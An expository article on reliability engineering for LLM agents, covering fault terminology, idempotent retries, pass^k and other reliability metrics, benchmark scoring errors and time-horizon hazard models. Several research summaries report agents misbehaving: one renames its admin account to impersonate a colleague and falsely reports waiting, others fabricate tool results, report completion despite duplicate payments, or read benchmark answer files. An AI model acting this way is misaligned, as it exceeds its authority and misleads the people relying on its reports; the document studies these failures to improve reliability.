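# Reliability engineering for LLM agents: modular design, error containment and verification

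## What an LLM agent is and what reliability means for it

An LLM agent is a large language model, a program that continues text, running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out through a tool, and the model receives the result as text and uses it to choose the next action. Organisations already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Reliability engineering aims to make agents dependable in this everyday use, where failures come from mistakes rather than attacks. It takes most of its ideas from fault-tolerant computing, and much of the difficulty is finding out which of them still hold when a language model chooses the actions.

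### The loop, followed through one agent

For example, a small online shop might use an agent to clear a queue of refund requests. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, limits each refund to what the customer paid, and requires a manager's approval for any refund above $200. The agent has five tools, one each for fetching the next request, looking up an order, issuing a refund through an outside payment company, sending email, and passing a request to a member of staff.

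Before the model produces anything, ordinary software called the harness assembles its input, which consists of the shop's instructions and rules and a description of each tool. This text is the context, and it is all the information the model has about the job. The model first writes a call to the fetching tool, in a text format that the harness can read. The harness runs the call, which returns a message from a customer whose $60 kettle arrived cracked, and adds the message to the context. The model then writes a call to the order look-up, and the harness adds the result, which shows that the customer paid $60, the kettle was delivered nine days ago and there was no earlier refund. Next the model writes a call for a $60 refund, and then an email to the customer. Each call to the model, together with the action it leads to, is one step. The loop continues until the queue is empty or the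 harness stops it at a set limit. The whole pass is a run, and its full record is the trajectory.

Reid and colleagues describe the cycle as plan, act and observe, and they distinguish an agent from a fixed workflow by this loop. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance. In the refund agent, the model picks each step based on the last result, so two runs over the same queue can take different paths. In their survey of 355 papers, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that developers therefore have to test the agent's behaviour across many possible paths.

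The context also grows with each model call unless the harness cuts something, and a queue of forty requests at four steps each takes 160 calls. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that the input and output of one call can contain together. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent. The harness then has to drop or summarise older material. Some of the methods Codex uses to manage its context came out of bugs that users reported, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

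State is broader than context. It includes the harness's list of finished requests, the shop's order database, the payment company's ledger and the customers' inboxes. The model's context contains only a small part of this state, and that part may be out of date.

Writers use the word "harness" differently. Reid and colleagues use it only for the software that runs the loop, and call the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses it for the loop, tools, context management and guardrails together. The wider sense is more useful for reliability, because a defect in any of these parts can ruin a run. Anthropic also warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what the model cannot do by itself, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. This applies to nearly every safeguard an engineer might build, so a check that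 was useful with last year's model may catch nothing this year.

### Faults, errors and failures

People use the words fault, error and failure more or less interchangeably in everyday speech, which makes it hard to ask where a bad refund came from. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines each one separately. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

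Suppose the shop's look-up tool returns a customer's most recent order whenever a message contains no order number. For months this fault is dormant, doing no harm because nearly every customer has only one order. Then a customer with two orders writes in about the cracked kettle, and the tool returns an $85 toaster. The fault is now active, and the context contains an error, the wrong order with the wrong amount. Nobody outside has lost anything yet. If the model detects the mismatch with the kettle in the customer's message and looks again, the error disappears. If it does not, the shop pays out $85, which is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to a failure, and most reliability engineering techniques act after an error occurs and before it causes one.

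Which label applies depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the look-up tool is treated as its own system, it has already failed, because it gave the agent the wrong order. For the agent, that failure is a fault. The agent's wrong refund is in turn a fault for the shop's bookkeeping. Failures spread this way through systems with many parts, including those in which several agents pass work to each other.

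A fault can also be in the instructions. If the shop's instructions don't say that orders bought with gift vouchers get voucher refunds, the agent may pay out cash while obeying every rule it has. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because a specification can fail to describe what the system is for. From the outside, it may look just like a model mistake or a tool defect. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic had this difficulty in telling causes apart with its Claude Research product, in which a lead agent sends other agents to search. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, and the team could not tell whether poor queries, bad choice of sources or broken tools were to blame until it added tracing, a detailed log of each execution.

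In the older field, reliability means continuity of correct service. It is only one part of dependability, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) observes that writers on agents tend to use "reliability" to mean dependability as a whole. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is being able to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, which is succeeding consistently over repeated trials. An agent that gets a kind of refund right nine times in ten has the capability, but the shop still cannot let it process those refunds unsupervised.

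### Finishing, finishing within the rules, and stopping safely

We can call something a failure only if we have specified what correct service would have been. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*). For the refund agent, the outcome condition *G* might be that every request in the queue has a decision and every approved customer has the right sum. The invariants *I*, which must hold throughout, would include that no order is refunded more than the customer paid. The set of authorised actions *A* excludes refunds above $200 without approval. The budget *B* might be 500 steps.

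An agent completes the task if *G* is true of the final state. It completes the task within the rules if, in addition, every action it took belonged to *A* and the invariants held. It stops safely if it does not complete the task but ends in a way the specification permits, such as handing a doubtful request to staff.

A test of *G* checks only the run's final state. If the agent refunds a $340 order without asking the manager, who would have approved it, the final balances are correct but the run still broke a rule. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a study of agents whose requests time out, Li (2026) uses a stricter test that counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunds it.

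*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tried to measure how often agents complete a task but behave unacceptably along the way. It tested three models from 2025 on the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that includes refunds, and reviewed the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those runs contained a violation, defined broadly to include breaking policy, misquoting policy to the customer, claiming an action that never happened, and leaving a direct question unanswered. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested, and a manual review of 131 cases found defects in the benchmark itself. The upper figure therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often agents take forbidden actions. But even the lower figure is enough to make the completion rate alone a poor guide to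 whether a shop would find the agent acceptable.

Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-halt if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting, and fail-safe if its failures are all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit the service would have provided. A refund that waits a day for a human is a minor failure. But an agent that passes every request to staff is useless even though it never breaks a rule, so safety and task completion can conflict and need to be measured separately. Stopping is also unsafe at some points in a task. If the refund agent halts after sending the money but before the payment is recorded, the next run may pay again.

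Wang and colleagues describe a run, taken from a simulated software company, that met none of the three standards. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For 81 more turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes. The agent completed nothing, renamed an account when the task gave it no authority to do so, and never gave up and told anyone.

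### Modularity, containment and verification

Engineers have three broad aims when they try to prevent this sort of thing.

Modularity means dividing the work into parts with narrow, well-defined connections. In the refund agent, one part might decide whether a customer qualifies, and another might issue the payment, accepting only an order number and an amount. Module boundaries come from older engineering. Avižienis and colleagues list them, along with hiding each part's internal details from the others, among the ways to keep faults out of a system during development.

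Containment means stopping an error from spreading or limiting the damage it does. For example, the payment component could block a second refund on the same order, whatever the model outputs. The idea comes from fault isolation, in which self-checking components form boundaries that an error cannot cross undetected.

Verification is checking a result before the system relies on it, for example by recomputing the refund from the order database. It builds on the idea of redundancy, which von Neumann analyzed mathematically in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956). His method feeds the same input to several identical machines and accepts the majority result. This keeps error under control if the machines err independently and each basic component errs less than about one time in six.

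Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as protection against physical faults, since hardware parts tend to fail separately, but not against reproducible design faults, which every copy shares. The independence condition matters a great deal for agents because three calls to the same language model look more like copies of one design than three separate pieces of hardware.

### Where the older methods stop fitting

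Wang and colleagues identify three classical problems that take a new form in agents. The problems concern the requests an agent sends, the information it keeps, and its external effects.

A conventional program that gets no answer to a request can send the identical request again. To make this safe, it attaches an idempotency key, a unique label that tells the receiving service which requests are repeats. The service acts on each key only once and answers any repeat with the original result. An agent's model, however, writes the request anew each time. It might first request a $60 refund, then a $65 refund that includes postage and has a new key, and the payment company will treat these as two refunds. If the model keeps the key but changes the amount, a service that follows the usual convention rejects the call.

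Li tested how much this matters in a sandbox of six simulated services, with nine models and deliberately broken requests. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate action fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Rewriting requests is therefore a weakness, but in this experiment it mattered less than the lack of keys.

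Conventional systems protect stored information with integrity checks, which confirm that nobody has altered or damaged a record since the program wrote it. But an LLM agent's record can be false from the start. If the refund agent notes "return received" for a parcel it never looked up, the note passes every integrity check and a backup will restore it faithfully. A summary can also turn "not checked" into "verified" without anyone noticing. When Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 71 began with something wrong in the agents' plans, beliefs or working notes, and 25 began with a fabrication, such as a look-up result that no look-up had produced. A language model did the tracing and the study has no measure of its agreement with human annotators, so the exact counts are uncertain. The results still suggest that protecting an agent's data requires more than guarding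 against corruption.

An agent also affects services it does not control. A database can cancel a half-finished transaction because it holds all the relevant records. But the refund agent sends money through a payment company and emails to other people's inboxes. Restoring the agent to an earlier point reverses neither the refund nor the emails, and may also erase the agent's only record that the refund went through. Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often keep no separate list of the external effects they have already caused.

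This last problem is the oldest of the three, since networked software has always had to cope with lost messages, and better models don't eliminate it. In Li's sandbox, frontier models told to act exactly once almost never repeated an action when checking the service could show whether the first attempt had worked (0.5% of episodes). When the first request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and in 56% of episodes the agent tried again and both requests took effect. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, so a shop that relied on its refund agent's report would usually not learn of the second payment.

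## How agent reliability is measured

Most benchmarks run an agent once on each task and report the share of tasks it completed. Suppose a shop tests two refund agents, and each scores 90% across ten kinds of request. The first always handles nine kinds correctly and always gets gift-voucher orders wrong. The second gets each kind right nine times in ten, and nobody can tell in advance which requests it will get wrong. The shop can use the first agent if it sends voucher orders to staff, but it would have to check every refund the second agent handles. Testers cannot distinguish these agents from a single run per task, so they have to repeat each task.

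### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two statistics summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, each averaged over tasks. Researchers already used pass@k for code generation when *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others, then

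pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

The second refund agent has a *p* = 0.9 chance of success on each attempt. In eight attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, but its chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The first agent always succeeds on nine kinds of request (*p* = 1) and always fails on the tenth (*p* = 0), so its pass^8 is still 90%.

Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. For example, five runs can form ten different groups of three. If four of the five runs succeeded, four of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

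The right statistic depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with good tests can sample several patches and discard the bad ones, so a high pass@k is useful. A shop's refund agent needs a high pass^k because every refund it issues takes effect. The choice of statistic can reverse the ranking of two models. On the engineering tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

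*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business workflows, such as refunds. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times, and success was judged from the records each attempt left. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts overall and completed 47.5% of the workflows all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the workflows all 20 times. The two models were therefore about 9 percentage points apart in average success but 30 points apart in consistent success. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the workflows at least once but only 11% every time.

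If Claude Opus 5's failures had been spread evenly across the tasks, its pass^20 would have been 0.665²⁰, or less than 0.1%. Its measured pass^20 of 47.5% means it handled nearly half the tasks dependably and its failures were concentrated in the rest, so it resembles the first refund agent more than the second. Raising an agent's average accuracy to the power *k* therefore gives a lower bound on pass^k, often a very loose one.

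### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

pass^k leaves out how an agent copes with a reworded request, whether it can flag its own likely mistakes, and how much damage the mistakes do. The broadest attempt to measure these together comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, took four dimensions from engineering practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture, and defined twelve metrics for them. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

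| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's action sequence into another's |
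| Consistency | Resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields and changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
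| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run received a higher confidence rating than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that had one |

For outcome consistency, four successes in five runs give *p̂* = 0.8 and a score of (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes in five give 0.04, and five in five give 1. Five failures also give 1, because the metric is meant to measure consistency separately from capability. The first preprint mistakenly used a different variance estimate, which gave a score of zero to every task with both successes and failures, so consistency figures quoted from it are out of date.

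An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and wrong actions, or the reverse. Suppose a refund agent reports 70% confidence after every refund and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but the shop can't use the ratings to choose which refunds to check. Another agent reports 60% after every correct refund and 50% after every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but its discrimination is perfect, so the shop could catch every error by reviewing the refunds rated 50%. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

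The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and each of 26 tasks from the airline part of τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero where the model allowed it. Small numerical differences in the hardware still make such runs diverge.

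Further runs varied the instructions and the tools. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction as a hurried user might, with typos and fragments. Software changed date formats and field names in the tools and injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with probability 0.2 per call. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the trajectories for rule violations.

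### What the fifteen models showed

A Princeton project found that agents' reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The project's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows accuracy from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

These two ranges are hard to compare directly. The least accurate agent had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it kept failing the same tasks. A weak agent can start with a high consistency score and have little room to improve, which flattens the trend. pass^k doesn't have this problem, because consistent failure doesn't raise it.

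Outcome consistency was low, as agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action across runs but in a different order. Their token use and computing time also varied, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget.

Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Higher accuracy alone may explain some of this, since an agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated when its success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scored 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and tied for the lowest score of the fifteen agents. A shop could not rely on that agent's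 confidence ratings to decide which cases a person should review.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

In the robustness tests, paraphrasing the instructions reduced accuracy by about 14% relative to normal, averaged over the dashboard's 15 agents, while tool faults reduced it by about 3%. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but the fault test was milder than its 0.2 fault probability implies. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before it returns an error. The agent would therefore see an error on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%. The near-perfect fault scores may mostly reflect how rarely agents had to handle a fault.

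*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) independently found that language models are sensitive to wording. It tested models without tools on validated rewordings of factual and mathematical questions, and their answers switched between right and wrong even where average accuracy stayed stable. The Princeton prompt metric is a ratio of two averages, so it misses switches that cancel out and may understate this sensitivity.

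### Limits of the study, and an objection

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of agents' work, that they used only one harness per benchmark, and that a language model judged safety. They add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. Five runs per task are also too few to reveal rare failures. An agent that fails one time in twenty has a 77% chance of passing all five runs. Aviation certification, one of the fields the study draws on, aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

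A more basic objection is that reliability is redundant once a model is capable enough, because an agent that always succeeds is consistent, and is also calibrated if it always reports full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Agents with the same imperfect accuracy can still differ in reliability, as the two refund agents do.

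That reply justifies measuring reliability separately. It leaves open how closely consistency follows capability in practice, and a result from October 2026 suggests that the link can be strong. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents three times on each of a set of fault-diagnosis cases, using OpenAI's Luna and the stronger Sol. With Sol, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Most of the benefit of the better model was that it repeated successes the weaker one had achieved only sometimes. (Whether better models could make reliability engineering unnecessary is a larger question, taken up with deployed systems.)

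### Newer models

The Princeton dashboard includes no model released after May 2026, so evidence on later models comes from other tests. Most of these tests still show a gap between occasional and consistent success. On *E-Bench* (2026), which requires agents to make exact changes in simulated products, Kimi-K3 solved 88% of tasks in at least one of three attempts and 59% in all three. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with two harnesses on 17 engineering-simulation tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with the OpenHands harness, reached a pass^3 of 79%.

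*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests single answers and includes the most recent models. It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that share its logic. Every model answered every question six times.

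The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 percentage points on single tries and by 29 points when all sixteen answers had to be correct.

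The missing 14% reflects consistent errors as well as random ones. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half came from questions on which its answers varied. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The questions are also harder than average for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model on a test panel had failed. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, but they did not answer repeatedly, so there is no human figure comparable to the 86%.

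The models had no tools and took a single turn, so this is not a test of agents, but it does show consistency improving quickly. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, accuracy on one try rose from 86% to 93%, and the sixteen-answer score rose from 50% to 74%. Longer reasoning also helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35% at its lowest tested effort to 68% at its highest, although at either setting it could answer at least one question in almost every family. The gain was much smaller for pictures than for text and symbols.

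### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

All these scores depend on the benchmark grading runs correctly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was much higher on the cleaned set. Calibration also improved, since a faulty key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a wrong key can mark the agent wrong on every run.

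In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such errors are by re-examining 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Scoring errors ranged from none in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks specific database fields, to more than a fifth of runs on WebArena, where answer matching rejected acceptable responses.

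Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so they give no rate for undeserved passes, which also occur. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some τ-bench tasks have an empty answer key, which an agent might satisfy by guessing or making a trivial change. The Princeton team found that its GAIA agents could access a file of correct answers stored beside their input, and that many had looked up answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked both routes before producing the final results.

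Grading errors that vary from run to run distort pass^k in particular. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct runs at random, a perfect agent will score 98% on single attempts but only 67% on pass^20. A simulated customer who sometimes gives the wrong order number has the same effect, because the benchmark counts the resulting failure against the agent.

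## How errors accumulate over a long run

The statistic pass^k multiplies chances of success across separate runs of a task. Within a single run, the chances of success also multiply across steps when each step depends on the ones before it, so an agent that rarely errs on any one step can still fail most of its long tasks.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps went, and one wrong step makes the whole run fail. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step run succeeds 90% of the time. The probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ = 0.4998). A run of 160 steps, the length of the shop's refund queue, succeeds 20% of the time.

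Setting *p*ⁿ equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length of run an agent can manage at that rate:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it increases the length of run that succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. They also asked models to look up and add long lists of numbers in one answer. GPT-5 gave the right total at least 80% of the time for up to 2,176 numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 for up to 432. Under the formula, those lengths correspond to 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect.

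High reliability over a long run requires a very low error rate at each step. By the same formula, the refund agent can get only about one step in 16,000 wrong if it is to clear the 160-step queue without a mistake 99% of the time.

All these figures rely on the assumptions that steps are independent and equally risky, that every step is necessary, and that the agent never recovers from an error. None of these assumptions is quite true of the refund agent.

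Errors tend to cluster because some runs contain a confusing case and others don't. Suppose the agent makes no errors in half of its runs and gets each step right 98% of the time in the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is 99%, but 62% of its 69-step runs succeed, compared with 50% if its accuracy were 99% in every run. Similarly, pass^k is higher when failures are concentrated in a few tasks.

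Many steps also don't depend on each other. A botched email about one request does not affect the next request in the queue. At four steps per request, the agent handles each request correctly with probability 0.99⁴, or 96%. It therefore gets about 38 of the 40 right, even though it completes the whole queue without an error only one time in five. The *p*ⁿ model fits a chain in which each result feeds the next, such as tracking down why the shop's accounts don't balance.

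The largest omission is recovery from errors. When the look-up tool returns a toaster and the model detects that the customer wrote about a kettle, the run still succeeds despite the error.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, since one agent may need twice as many as another for the same job. The usual alternative comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the research organisation METR updates as new models appear. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to complete it. For each agent, it fits a curve of success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

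A two-hour horizon describes how demanding a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and METR tries to exclude any that split easily into independent parts. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

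*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *T*, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, and an 80% chance becomes 64%. This is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, and it gives the same answer however one divides the task.

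The exponential model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve with one fewer parameter, but Ord made no formal statistical comparison.

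People's results did not fit a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

### Whether the risk falls during a task

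Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted the same data with a Weibull curve. This curve adds one parameter, the shape *k*:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*).

The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had a *k* of about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but *k* barely changed, so the hazard declined in much the same way.

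*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves mix tasks of different difficulty, so we cannot conclude from them that an agent that survives the first part of a task has understood it and is less likely to fail later.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours for a given agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent's average success rate is then 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 72% at one hour would give only 7% at eight. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind, which can make the agent appear to become safer as it works.

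Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao makes it exact. Zhao's model assumes that tasks differ in difficulty but that the mix is the same at every length. Under that assumption, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, so the risk of failure could fall, stay constant or rise as a task goes on.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, since both involve two hours at the same hazard. If the two runs succeed together more often than that, the hazard rises within the task. METR already runs each task several times, and its results differ greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model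 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For nine of the ten frontier models in the newer data, the main estimate pointed to a rising hazard. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers, the estimate no longer pointed to a rising hazard for any of the ten.

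The test also works only if the opening of a long task is as hard as the same work done alone. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. gpt-oss-20b did 31 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to step 96 than when it ended at 48, and the longer lists explained about half of that drop.

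These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, the result undermines the idea that a step has a fixed *p*. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short chain. Dividing a long task can therefore help by reducing the context the model has to handle, if the value passed on is correct.

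### From a 27-hour horizon to dependable work

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of about 196 days (6.4 months) over its full record. METR needed the new tasks because the old set had become too easy, and since May it had warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

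Few businesses would accept a 50% success rate. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two hazard models give very different estimates of how long a task can be at higher success rates. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the formulas, not measurements, and they use a shape parameter of 0.7, a round value near the fitted ones.

| Required success rate | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, Weibull with *k* = 0.7 |
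|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 minutes |

Because the Weibull curve places more of the risk at the start of a task, it gives lower success rates than a constant hazard on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and higher rates on longer ones. On a 108-hour task, the agent would succeed 16% of the time under the Weibull curve and 6% under a constant hazard.

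The formulas can also be used to estimate how long the 99% horizon would take to reach the current 50% horizon of 27 hours. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, which puts it about six doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would catch up in about 22 months. Under the Weibull curve, it would take about 31 months. Both estimates assume that the pace holds and that the shape of the curve does not change.

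Nobody has measured the bottom row of the table directly. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to time, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, but their growth rate does not determine their length. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though the two fit the data about equally well.

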